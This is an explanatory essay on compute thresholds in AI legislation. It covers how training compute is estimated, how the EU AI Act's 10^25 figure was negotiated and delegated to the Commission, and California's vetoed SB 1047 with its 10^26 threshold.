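# Compute thresholds for frontier AI in legislation, and whether legislatures should set them

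## What a compute threshold is and what it decides

A compute threshold is an amount of total training computation above which a law treats an AI model or its developer differently. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets one at 10^25 operations. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws with a threshold ten times as high, at 10^26. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold has extra safety duties, such as telling a public authority about the model, testing it for dangerous abilities or publishing a safety plan.

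Thresholds are common in law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which the state's governor requested, defines a threshold as a simple rule that compares a quantity with a fixed value and gives more scrutiny to whatever exceeds it. American banks with $250 billion or more in assets get closer supervision from the Federal Reserve, and businesses with less than $500,000 in yearly revenue are exempt from some record-keeping under federal labour law. The AI laws are odd because the quantity they use is a count of arithmetic operations. A bank's assets bear fairly directly on the damage its failure would do, but a count of operations has no such direct link to harm, so the case for using it rests on a chain of correlations.

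### Counting the operations

The models these laws cover are very large sets of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. Training adjusts the parameters. For a language model, the training program feeds in text split into tokens (words or parts of words), has the model predict the next token, and shifts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. This arithmetic is mostly multiplication and addition of numbers with a fractional part. Each such calculation is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of these operations used in training.

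A compute threshold is a total number of operations, which is easy to confuse with the speeds that chip makers quote in FLOP per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI data centres, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second. In a week, it performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At that rate, about 5,300 such chips running constantly at full speed would reach 10^25 operations in ten weeks.

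Chips never do run at full speed throughout, so it is often simpler to start from the model. For each token, computing the prediction takes about two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many again. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, derives the formula this way. It adds that some models use only some of their parameters for each token, and that only those active parameters count. The study shares its title and one author with Heim and Koessler's paper.

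Llama 3.1 405B, for example, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, according to the company's technical paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Six times 4.05 × 10^11 times 1.56 × 10^13 is about 3.8 × 10^25, which is also the figure Meta reports. That is almost four times the EU threshold and well under half of the American state one. *UberWeb* (2026) applies the same formula to Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, and gets 1.7 × 10^24, about a sixth of the EU threshold. Llama 3.1 405B has about fifty times as many parameters as Qwen3-8B but took only about 22 times as much compute, because Qwen3-8B was trained on more than twice as much text.

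The formula leaves out some operations, mainly those that increase with the length of the texts. When Erben and colleagues included these for the Llama model, they got 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6 per cent. A second method multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the length of the run and the share of top speed they actually reached, which is usually between 20 and 60 per cent for language models. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of close to 10^15 operations per second. At 40 per cent of top speed, they would need about 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations. The Commission's guidelines accept either method, according to *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline*, a note by the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner. Across 23 pairs of estimates, Erben and colleagues found that the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average.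 That difference matters mainly for models close to the threshold, whose legal status it could decide.

People disagree more about which computation to count than about how to calculate it. After the main training run, called pre-training, developers refine a model with further rounds of training on chosen examples and human feedback. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They argue that the evidence linking compute to performance comes from that stage and that the later rounds usually add only about 1 per cent. The AI Act's explanatory text, by contrast, includes the later rounds. A year after Heim and Koessler wrote, those rounds had grown. Erben and colleagues estimate that they made up about 20 per cent of the compute budget for R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and advise counting by default everything that directly updates the final model's parameters.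 According to *Beyond Training* (2026), no existing regime attaches a duty to the computation a finished model uses to answer questions.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

The main reason for basing a threshold on compute is that compute tracks capability. Researchers have found that a model's prediction error falls predictably as training compute rises, a relationship described by scaling laws. Lower error tends to go with better performance on practical tasks. A more capable model can do more damage because people can misuse it in more ways and because more people will depend on it. Each of these links is loose, and even Heim and Koessler, who favour compute thresholds, call compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

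Another advantage of a compute threshold is that a developer can estimate training compute while still planning the run, before anyone can test the model's abilities or count its users. The EU legislators gave this reason in their explanatory text, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces as *Recital 112*. It says that training takes considerable planning, including allocating computing resources in advance, so a company can know beforehand that a model will cross the threshold.

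Outsiders can also check the figure in principle, because a cloud company that rents out chips can see how much computing a customer has used without seeing the model's design or its data. Little such checking happens yet, and Erben and colleagues think comprehensive checking will remain limited without new legal powers or international agreements. Bommasani and colleagues cite New York's experience with an earlier AI rule to warn that a law may have little effect when companies alone decide whether it applies to them.

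The last reason is that compute costs money, so a high threshold spares small firms. Heim and Koessler estimate that the chips for a final training run cost about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26. These figures assume a rental price they call optimistic, and leave out staff and earlier experiments. As chips get cheaper, a fixed threshold protects fewer small developers. California's SB 53 adds a second safeguard by placing its fullest duties only on "large" frontier developers, which *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) describes as those above a revenue threshold.

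The alternatives to a compute threshold all have faults, and compute is preferable more for its convenience than for its accuracy. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a threshold based on staff numbers could miss OpenAI and Anthropic, which are small by that measure, and catch large firms in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. Tests of dangerous capabilities come closer to what lawmakers care about, but there is little agreement on how to run them, a developer can choose favorable ones, and it is very hard to prove that a model lacks an ability.

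### A first filter

Heim and Koessler base their main argument on that trade-off between how easily a quantity can be measured and how well it indicates risk. They propose that stricter requirements should depend on better measures of risk. Crossing a compute threshold should only require the developer to notify the regulator, test the model and assess its risks. The test results should then determine which safeguards the developer must adopt, using capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which stronger protection becomes necessary. Some precautions, such as tight security around the model, can also start at the compute threshold, provided that the developer may drop them if they prove unnecessary. The US Environmental Protection Agency similarly carries out a full risk assessment only if the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level.

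If a compute threshold used as an initial filter catches a harmless model, the developer loses some time and money on tests. Missing a dangerous model is more serious, because the filter doesn't send it on for testing. The AI Act addresses this by letting the Commission, the EU's executive body, classify a model as a systemic risk on other grounds, including its number of users. Bommasani and colleagues take a similar view but are less supportive of compute thresholds. They argue that lawmakers should not use training compute alone, and that if they use it at all, it may work best as an initial filter.

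In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab Cohere For AI, argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changing too fast, for any fixed number to work well. She adds that no government has justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over another number.

The two sides disagree less on the first point than they seem to. Heim and Koessler cite Hooker when they concede that compute is a crude proxy, but they argue that a first filter needs only a rough correlation and that nothing else available before training does better. Her second point is harder to answer. In mid-2024 Heim and Koessler placed the most advanced existing models between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. A threshold of 10^25 therefore covered models already on the market, while one of 10^26 covered only models that no company had yet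 officially reported training. Choosing between them meant deciding whether to examine the present generation or wait for the next, which no measurement can settle. Erben and colleagues make the same point about the EU's figure, arguing that the right level depends on which models the regulator wants to catch, how many its staff can examine and how much cost it is willing to put on developers. They advised raising the figure to 10^26 because 10^25 would cover too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk.

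### Coverage, duties and red lines

A law on a dangerous technology can set who is covered, what they must do, and what risk is unacceptable. Only the last is a red line, a limit on risk or capability that nobody may cross. Road law does all three. A weight threshold determines which lorry drivers need a special licence, keeping a logbook is a duty, and the speed limit is a red line. A compute threshold normally works like the weight threshold, by determining who is covered.

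Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with more than 10^25 operations, the compute threshold in Article 51 of the EU's AI Act. Under that article, reproduced on the website *AI Act Documents*, a general-purpose model above the threshold "shall be presumed to have high impact capabilities", and the law therefore classes it as posing systemic risk. Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The provider may contest the presumption by arguing that its particular model poses no systemic risk. Companies that put a model on the market before August 2025, as Meta did, have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The rules don't forbid companies from training or releasing a model because of its size.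 Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies that neglect their duties.

The duty to mitigate risk is the closest the Act comes to setting a limit, but the Act gives no figure for how much risk may remain. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which surveys AI regulation in several jurisdictions, finds that no major framework has yet defined "acceptable risk" in measurable terms. California's law largely leaves that definition to the companies. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), a large developer must publish and follow its own framework, which sets out how it tests for dangerous capabilities and what precautions it will take when a model reaches them.

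Whether a compute threshold is a red line depends on the consequence the law attaches to it, and lawmakers could choose a ban. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and separates "strict" thresholds, above which an activity is prohibited, from "regulated" ones, above which it needs a licence or monitoring. Four of the proposals give numbers, and their strict limits on training compute range from 10^24 to 10^27. One of them, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, sets the ban at 10^25, the same figure at which the EU asks for a notification. That treaty would make it illegal to train a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B.

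More often, people who call for red lines in AI mean levels of risk. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies committed to decide for themselves which severe risks they would treat as intolerable unless adequately mitigated. 27 countries and the EU announced there that they intended to define such thresholds too. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) read the governments' announcement as a sign that regulators were ready to challenge limits the industry had set for itself.

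### Who chooses

Several bodies could set a compute threshold, and most of them have already done so. A legislature can write the number into a statute. A head of government can set it by executive order, as President Biden did in 2023 with a figure of 10^26, though his successor rescinded the order. An agency can set or revise it using power delegated by the legislature, such as the power the AI Act gives the Commission over the 10^25 figure. Developers can also set their own limits, as the companies at Seoul promised to do for intolerable risk.

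Who should set a compute threshold, and what would make that choice democratic? The people or bodies that could set it answer to different people, and they differ in how much they know about the technology and how quickly they can change their minds. The choice might count as democratic because elected members voted on the figure itself, or because they delegated the decision and can take it back. Whether it counts might also depend on whether the public hears the reasons for it.

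## The EU AI Act: a figure of 10^25 that the Commission may change

The European Commission proposes EU laws. The European Parliament, which voters elect directly, and the Council, which represents the national governments, must both approve them. When Parliament and the Council want different texts, negotiators from all three institutions usually agree on one in closed meetings called trilogues. The figure of 10^25 entered the AI Act around the time of its last trilogue, in December 2023, more than two and a half years after the Commission proposed the law.

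### How the figure entered the text

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 had no rules for general-purpose models. It regulated AI by use, with the heaviest duties on systems for purposes such as hiring or policing, so a model that could serve almost any purpose had no obvious place in it. The Council added an article on general-purpose systems in December 2022, and Parliament added one on foundation models, the large models on which those systems run, in June 2023. Parliament's text set no compute threshold, but it would have required developers to document the computing power they used. RCG, a research group on global catastrophic risks, suggested building a threshold on that requirement in a position paper for the negotiations. It proposed 10^24 operations, which it said only seven models then exceeded.

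By October 2023, the governments were discussing a threshold of their own. Officials from Spain, which held the Council's rotating presidency, described it to the other governments in a note of 17 October, the Council of the European Union's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023). They wanted extra duties for "very capable" foundation models, meaning models that go beyond the state of the art and that people may not yet fully understand. They said nobody had the tools to predict or measure such capabilities, so researchers had turned to proxies such as training compute. They gave no number but suggested a level matching the best models expected in 2024 or 2025, so that the rule would cover the most advanced models when the Act took effect. They acknowledged that the proxy came from very recent research on language models alone.

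This note already contains much of the final mechanism. A model above the threshold would count as very capable unless its provider showed otherwise, and a new AI Office could add models below it in exceptional cases. Spain also proposed a separate tier for widely used systems, with provisional thresholds of 10,000 business users or 45 million end users. With transparency rules for every foundation model, the plan had three tiers, as the AI company Nyonic (2023) noted in its response.

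After the trilogue of 24 October, Parliament gave up its plan to put the same rules on all foundation models and seemed ready to accept tiers, according to Tech Policy Press' *Will disagreement over foundation models put the EU AI Act at risk*. France, supported by Germany and Italy, then opposed binding rules for these models. The three governments wanted codes of conduct, with sanctions only after systematic breaches and a proper study of what had gone wrong, according to press reports summarised in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *France, Germany and Italy push for codes of conduct*. As of 1 December, according to Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM, 2023), Parliament thought requirements necessary, the Commission and Spain backed two tiers, and the three governments wanted "mandatory self-regulation".

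The Commission had circulated a compromise on 19 November that kept the tiers but, in the law firm Taylor Wessing's judgement (2023), weakened the rules overall. A compute figure appeared on 28 November, when Spain put the presumption at 10^26 in a second Council of the European Union note titled *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023). When the final trilogue opened eight days later, the negotiators had the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), which gave the figure as 10^25. Other parts of the draft had also changed.

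| | Draft of 28 November | Text of 6 December | Act as adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute figure | 10^26 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| Number of business users | 10,000 in the EU puts a model in the top tier | No such test | One of several criteria in an annex |
| How the Commission changes the figure | Implementing act | Delegated act | Delegated act |
| Who must evaluate their models | All providers of general-purpose models | Providers of systemic-risk models | Providers of systemic-risk models |

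Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 probably brought GPT-4 under the law. GPT-4 was the OpenAI model behind the paid version of ChatGPT and the most prominent model of the day. OpenAI has not published its training compute, but Erben and colleagues, in their 2025 study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, repeat a report that OpenAI used about 25,000 A100 chips. At 35 per cent of their top speed of 312 trillion operations per second each, those chips would perform about 2 × 10^25 operations in three months. Even four months at 60 per cent would give only 5 × 10^25, half the higher threshold.

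Neither draft gives a reason for its figure or records who asked for the change. The header of the December text marks its differences from a "Commission compromise proposal v2", so the Commission had written at least one earlier version. The Commission may therefore have proposed the lower figure, but any of the three institutions could have asked for it. Erben and colleagues suggest that 10^25 was "likely" meant to catch models as capable as the most advanced ones of the time. The drafts lend this some support, since both define high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the most advanced models, and those models would have fallen below a threshold of 10^26.

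The negotiators settled the rules for general-purpose models within the first 22 hours of the final trilogue, Agence Europe reported, and reached a deal on the whole Act on 8 December. The deal was an agreement on principles, and officials still had to write much of the wording, the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Interpreting the EU's Political Agreement on the AI Act*. Although some governments tried informally to influence the text in the following weeks, according to a Euractiv article reposted by cur.at, the figure of 10^25 did not change.

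Elected members played little visible part in this. Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei led the negotiations for Parliament. In October, Euronews (2023) quoted Tudorache as saying that they were "hard at work" on technical criteria, and that any definition would cover models such as ChatGPT. IAPP's *AI Act co-rapporteurs to pitch 'high-impact' criteria*, a notice from an association of privacy professionals, reports that in early November the two drafted four criteria with firm thresholds for a meeting with the other institutions. On 15 November Benifei told reporters that leaving the rules to a later body might break the deadlock, but that "delegating is not the desired scenario", according to Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models*. Neither man named a compute figure in these remarks. A figure of 10^26 appeared in a Council document marked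 for restricted circulation, and 10^25 replaced it in a negotiating draft. Members did vote for the number in March 2024, as one line of a very long Act that Parliament approved by 523 votes to 46.

### What the lobbying changed

*Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an analysis of the provisional deal, describes the rules for foundation models as among the most heavily lobbied topics of the negotiations. Industry opposition to a compute threshold began while Spain's plan still had no figure for one. Google (2023) argued in an October paper that thresholds based on compute, training data or users were unsuitable. It wanted negotiators to reject the tier for widely used systems, regulate general-purpose systems only in high-risk applications, and leave the most advanced models to a code of practice that the Commission would write with industry and AI experts. Microsoft's *EU Artificial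 Intelligence Act* (2023), a set of recommendations from September, gave most weight to the foundation-model provisions and asked lawmakers to divide responsibility appropriately between the developers of models and the firms that build on them. OpenAI had made a related argument in 2022, when it told EU officials that its GPT-3 model was not in itself a high-risk system, according to a June 2023 report in Time magazine.

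As the final trilogue approached, some thirty trade associations wrote on 23 November that the idea of a "high-impact" model "cannot be measured and is not future-proof", according to Agence Europe's *Thirty organisations insist on need to base approach to legislation* (2023). Four days later another joint statement, DOT Europe's *AI Act* (2023), complained of diverging and unclear definitions. The objection about measurement had some force, since Spain's own officials had conceded in October that no tools existed for measuring these capabilities. But the officials' answer was to use a compute threshold as a proxy, and an industry that rejected both the capability test and the proxy was in effect asking for no tier.

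The national governments had more power than any company, because the Act could not pass without a large majority of them. Taylor Wessing attributes the French, German and Italian governments' change of position to pressure from AI companies at home. According to Stanford CRFM, Mistral, a French start-up that develops its own models, complained loudly about the burden of compliance. Tiers should have suited such companies because, as Tech Policy Press pointed out, the strictest duties would fall mainly on the leading developers, most of them outside Europe. A lower threshold made that protection less secure, because a European company hoping to catch up with OpenAI would have to cross 10^25.

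The lobbying had mixed results. Google failed to get rid of the compute threshold, but the tier for widely used systems disappeared. The November draft had required every provider of a general-purpose model to evaluate it, while the Act requires this only for models with systemic risk. The December text made the rules for providers of those models stricter by adding adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, and a duty to report the model's energy consumption. The three governments got their codes of practice, but as a way of showing compliance with binding duties. They also got something close to a period without sanctions, because the duties applied from August 2025 and the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until August 2026. Agence Europe concluded that Parliament's approach seemed to have prevailed. That is fair for the binding rules,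 though Parliament had originally wanted them for every foundation model.

The three governments made their demands just before the Commission's weaker compromise, which suggests that they may have influenced it. The timing is much weaker evidence of influence on the compute figure, which moved in the direction that industry would have liked least. None of this proves that any specific letter changed the text.

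### From a training run to a legal duty

Article 51 of the Act puts a general-purpose model in the systemic-risk class if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high impact capabilities. If a company trains a model with 2 × 10^25 operations, the Commission therefore doesn't have to prove anything about what the model can do.

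Article 52 gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission, starting when the model crosses the threshold or when it becomes known that it will, whichever is earlier. Erben and colleagues examined when a developer can be said to know this. Months before training, it has only a rough idea of the model's size and its maximum computing capacity. By the time it commits chips to the run, usually a few days to a few weeks before training starts, it has tested the design at smaller scale and can estimate the total with confidence. They recommend that the developer notify the Commission at that point, then report more fully once training ends and again once the model is final.

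The law makes it difficult to contest the presumption. The company has to show in its notification that, because of its specific characteristics, the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. If the company notifies before training, as the study recommends, it has no model to test yet. Erben and colleagues suggest that it could compare its planned design with existing models. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, it rejects them and the model stays in the class.

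The Commission may, on its own initiative, put a model below the threshold in the class, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. These include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, the estimated cost of training, results on capability tests, the model's degree of autonomy and its number of users. The 10,000-user test, which was removed from the main text in December 2023, is now in this annex. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once it reaches 10,000 registered business users, but this no longer puts it in the class automatically. A provider with new reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months.

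A scientific panel of independent experts can also start this process by sending the Commission a "qualified alert" under Article 90 when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class. The alert must identify the provider and give the facts and reasons behind the suspicion. The panel cannot classify a model itself. The Commission informs a board of national representatives of the alert and decides whether to investigate.

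A provider whose model is in the class has the duties to evaluate, mitigate, report and secure described earlier, on top of those that apply to every general-purpose model. The duties for every model cover technical documentation, information for firms that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. A company that publishes its model's parameters under an open-source licence is normally exempt from the first two, but not if the model poses systemic risk. Providers can show that they comply by following a code of practice, or persuade the Commission that another method is adequate. The Act largely leaves providers to decide how much risk they may accept under the code.

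The Commission published guidelines in July 2025 that settle some of the questions the Act leaves open. They use a much lower figure, 10^23, as an indication that a model is general-purpose at all. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model also becomes a provider if its changes take more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, that means further training of more than 10^25.

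The count is still uncertain for models built in other ways. Erben and colleagues consider a developer that trains ten models with 10^25 operations each and combines them into one. Adding up the operations gives 10^26, while counting only the largest model gives 10^25. They recommend counting only the largest, but admit that a developer could exploit this by combining one big model with many slightly smaller ones. The count is also unclear when a developer trains a model on text generated by another model. Under the Act's explanatory text, the compute used to generate that training text counts. Erben and colleagues would generally exclude it, because generating the text doesn't itself change the new model's parameters, and an auditor would struggle to tell which model wrote it.

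Most of this depends on what companies report. Erben and colleagues advise the Commission to ask for two separate estimates of training compute, investigate any model that performs unusually well for its declared figure, and set up protected channels for whistleblowers. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the powers to act on such information. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that it can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The Act applies whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion risks a fine of up to €300 million. The Commission can fine a provider just for refusing a request for information. The power to restrict a model matters for the question of red lines because it lets the Commission stop a particular model from being sold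 in the EU, though the Commission would have to justify this by the model's risks rather than its size.

### The power to change the number

Under Article 51, the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The December 2023 text only empowered the Commission to do this. The final text requires it, but the Commission judges what is necessary. The article mentions two developments that might justify a change, better algorithms and more efficient hardware. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, because developers can reach the same capability with less compute. More efficient hardware makes computing cheaper, so more companies pass the threshold, which can be a reason to raise it if the law is meant for the leading companies.

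A delegated act lets the Commission amend parts of a law on its own authority. Under Article 97, the Commission first consults experts from the member states, then adopts the act and sends it to Parliament and the Council. They have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. If neither objects, the new figure becomes law. To block it, Parliament needs a majority of all its members, currently 361 of 720. The Council needs a qualified majority, which for an objection means at least 20 of the 27 governments, representing 65 per cent of the EU's population. Neither body can substitute its own number at this stage, but either can revoke the Commission's power at any time. Otherwise, the power runs for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless one of them opposes renewal.

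Parliament won its veto in negotiations with the member states. Spain's November draft would have let the Commission change the figure by implementing act, a procedure in which a committee of national officials votes and Parliament cannot block the result. Spanish officials told the other governments that they would insist on implementing acts because these gave member states more involvement. But they listed the compute threshold among six disputed cases and warned that they would probably have to concede some of them, and they did concede the threshold. That concession probably mattered more for democratic control of the threshold than the drop from 10^26 to 10^25, because it gave directly elected members a say in every later figure.

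Legislators can still accept a change more easily than they can obtain one. A new figure proposed by the Commission takes effect unless they object. But the veto does not help legislators who want a different number when the Commission has proposed none. They must amend the Act itself, and only the Commission can formally propose an amendment.

### Advice to raise it, and the Commission's response

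Erben and colleagues, who did not speak for the Commission, gave the most detailed advice on how to use this power. They recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 because they thought it should identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They also considered how the threshold could keep identifying that group as models grew. From 2018 to 2024, the compute used for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year, roughly doubling every six months. A threshold set for six months therefore has to allow for a doubling before the next review.

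The study considers three ways to update the threshold. The first ties it to the largest known training run, for instance at a tenth of its size, so a run of 5 × 10^26 operations would set the threshold at 5 × 10^25. This needs no further decisions, but companies could not plan around it, and a leading developer could shift the threshold for everyone by choosing when to disclose a large run. It would also miss models that became more capable without using more compute. The second is a review at fixed intervals, which is predictable but encourages companies to time their training around the reviews. The third, which the study tentatively favours, is continuous assessment by a permanent expert body that could act when the technology changes. The study's summary recommends reviews twice a year, based on the number of models covered, recent gains in capability and evidence of more efficient algorithms.

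Erben and colleagues anticipate the objection that a higher figure would exempt models that would previously have had extra duties. As algorithms improve, models below any fixed threshold will come to match those that once exceeded it. They reply that lowering the threshold to include these models would also cover many old ones. They would rather use other powers for such cases and lower the threshold only as a last resort. The Act allows this, because the Commission can designate individual models under Annex XIII. However, each designation requires a decision backed by evidence, whereas the presumption applies without one. Their approach therefore depends on the Commission's capacity to find and assess the dangerous models below 10^26.

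The advice is also hard to reconcile with Article 97. With twice-yearly reviews, a new figure would wait at least three months for objections and possibly six, so one change might take effect only as the next review began. The advice includes publishing the range in which regulators expect future thresholds to fall, so that companies can plan training runs, which typically last two to six months. This would help developers, but Parliament and the Council would still be reacting to one figure while the Commission prepared another.

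The Commission kept 10^25 in its 2025 guidelines. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported on 9 April that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the figure, but that it had not committed to doing so. He wrote that the threshold still reflected the technology of late 2023 and that companies were expected to exceed it with tens of models in the coming months. He presented the issue as a test of whether the Act could adapt without making the law unpredictable for companies. An undated MLex notice, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reports that the Commission would brief the governments in September on plans for an update. If that means September 2025, the briefing had produced no commitment by the following April, but if it means September 2026, the Commission had begun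 to act.

### The Act reopened, the figure untouched

The legislature could have changed the number in the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation of 8 July 2026 that amended the AI Act in dozens of places. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in which the law firm Osborne Clarke marked every change, shows that Articles 51 and 52 stayed as they were in 2024. The threshold is still 10^25, and the Act still instructs the Commission to update it when necessary. The legislators did change the chapter on general-purpose models, rewriting part of Article 56 on how the Commission assesses codes of practice.

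The negotiators focused mostly on other issues. Talks broke down in late April after 12 hours because the institutions could not agree on how the Act should interact with existing rules for particular industries (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU policymakers fall short of agreeing on AI Act amendments*). They reached agreement on 7 May, under pressure because duties for high-risk AI systems would otherwise have started to apply on 2 August (IAPP, *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*). The Omnibus postponed those duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

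Some of the governments in the Council had been calling for an update that same spring, so the unchanged figure should not be read as a fresh endorsement of 10^25. They addressed the call to the Commission, which had the power to act on it, even though they were then negotiating amendments to the law that contains the number. Having delegated the figure, legislators seem to have treated it as the Commission's responsibility, and a crowded negotiation with a fixed deadline gave them little reason to take it back. The Commission had a duty to act only when it judged a change necessary. At the end of July 2026, the threshold was therefore still the one negotiators had agreed in December 2023, although both the legislature and the Commission had the authority to change it. Any delegated act adopted after that would not normally have taken effect before the end of October.

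## California's SB 1047: passed by the legislature, vetoed by the governor

SB 1047, a bill by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, would have set a compute threshold of 10^26 operations and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The EU's AI Act also set a compute threshold, but it left developers to judge how much risk was acceptable. Both houses of California's legislature passed SB 1047 in late August 2024, four weeks after the AI Act came into force. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

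### Which models the bill covered

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a "covered model" as one trained using more than 10^26 operations, the figure in President Biden's 2023 executive order, at a cost of more than $100 million. Developers would have had to reasonably assess that cost using average market prices for cloud computing when training began. Llama 3.1 405B, which took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, would not have qualified.

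The dollar threshold may well have been harder to meet than the compute threshold. At Heim and Koessler's estimate of $70 million for 10^26 operations, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26, so the bill would not have covered a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26. At higher prices the compute threshold would have mattered more at first, but computing gets cheaper. If the price halved, $100 million would buy almost 2.9 × 10^26 operations. The bill would also have raised the dollar threshold with inflation each year from 2026.

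A separate test applied to fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on additional data. A company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model and took on all the duties. Below that level, the original developer was apparently meant to be responsible for the modified copy as well. Read literally, though, the definition covered only fine-tuned copies that had cost more than $10 million to modify, which left out cheaper and far more common modifications. This looks like a drafting error.

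The legislature set the bill's initial compute thresholds, but the bill would have required the Government Operations Agency, a department of the state executive, to update both the 10^26 and the 3 × 10^25 figures by regulation by 1 January 2027 and every year afterwards. The agency would have had to consider how much compute had been used to train models already identified as likely to cause critical harm, any similar thresholds in federal law, and the views of academics, industry and open-source developers. If it had missed the first deadline, the original figures would have stayed in force until it acted.

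A new Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve each regulation. The governor would have appointed five of its nine members, with Senate confirmation: one each from the open-source community and the AI industry, and one expert each in weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and the security of critical infrastructure. The Speaker of the Assembly would have appointed two academics, and the Senate Rules Committee the other two members. No member could have had a financial interest in a company the board regulated. Legislators would have helped choose the people who approved the threshold, but the bill gave them no vote on the threshold itself, whereas the European Parliament can block a new one.

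The $100 million test also limited the agency's power. The legislature let the agency change the compute figure, which experts argue about, but kept the cost test, which protected small companies, in the statute. Suppose the agency had decided in 2028 that models trained with 10^25 operations were dangerous. At Heim and Koessler's price, such a model cost about $7 million, so lowering the compute figure would not have brought it under the law. Raising the figure could have exempted models, but only once it exceeded the amount of computing that $100 million would buy.

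The bill also required some outside checking by operators of large computing clusters. They had to identify any customer using enough computing power to train a covered model, assess whether the customer meant to train one, and be able to shut down the resources the customer was using. A cluster counted as large if its theoretical maximum speed was at least 10^20 operations per second, at which 10^26 operations take a little under 12 days.

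### The ban on unreasonable risk

Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, build in the ability to shut it down completely, and publish a safety and security protocol. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm and take reasonable care to install safeguards. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked compliance every year. The developer would also have had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

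Section 22603 prohibited a developer from making a covered model available to the public if there was "an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The developer could not use such a model internally either, except to train it, evaluate it or comply with the law. Critical harm meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also included harm on the same scale from a model acting with little human supervision in a way that would be a serious crime for a person, and other harms of comparable gravity. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

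Compute determined only which companies this ban covered. Under the bill, a company could lawfully release a model trained with 10^27 operations if the risk was reasonable. The AI Act, by contrast, requires providers to mitigate systemic risk but does not state in general terms when they must keep a model off the market.

The limit resembled a law against dangerous driving more than a speed limit, because it had no number in it. The developer would have judged the risk first, and a court would have made the final decision if the attorney general sued. In deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, the court would have considered how good its protocol was, how faithfully it had followed it, and how both compared with those of other developers of similarly powerful models, but none of these factors would have been conclusive. The comparison with other developers would have given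 the industry some influence over the standard, since a company could have pointed to its competitors' practices.

The bill provided stronger enforcement after harm than before it. The attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and up to 30 per cent for later ones. For a model whose training compute cost $100 million, the maximums would be $10 million and $30 million. These penalties applied only if the violation caused death, injury, damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. In other cases the attorney general could still ask a court for an injunction, which could have kept a model off the market before anyone was hurt.

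### How the clauses changed

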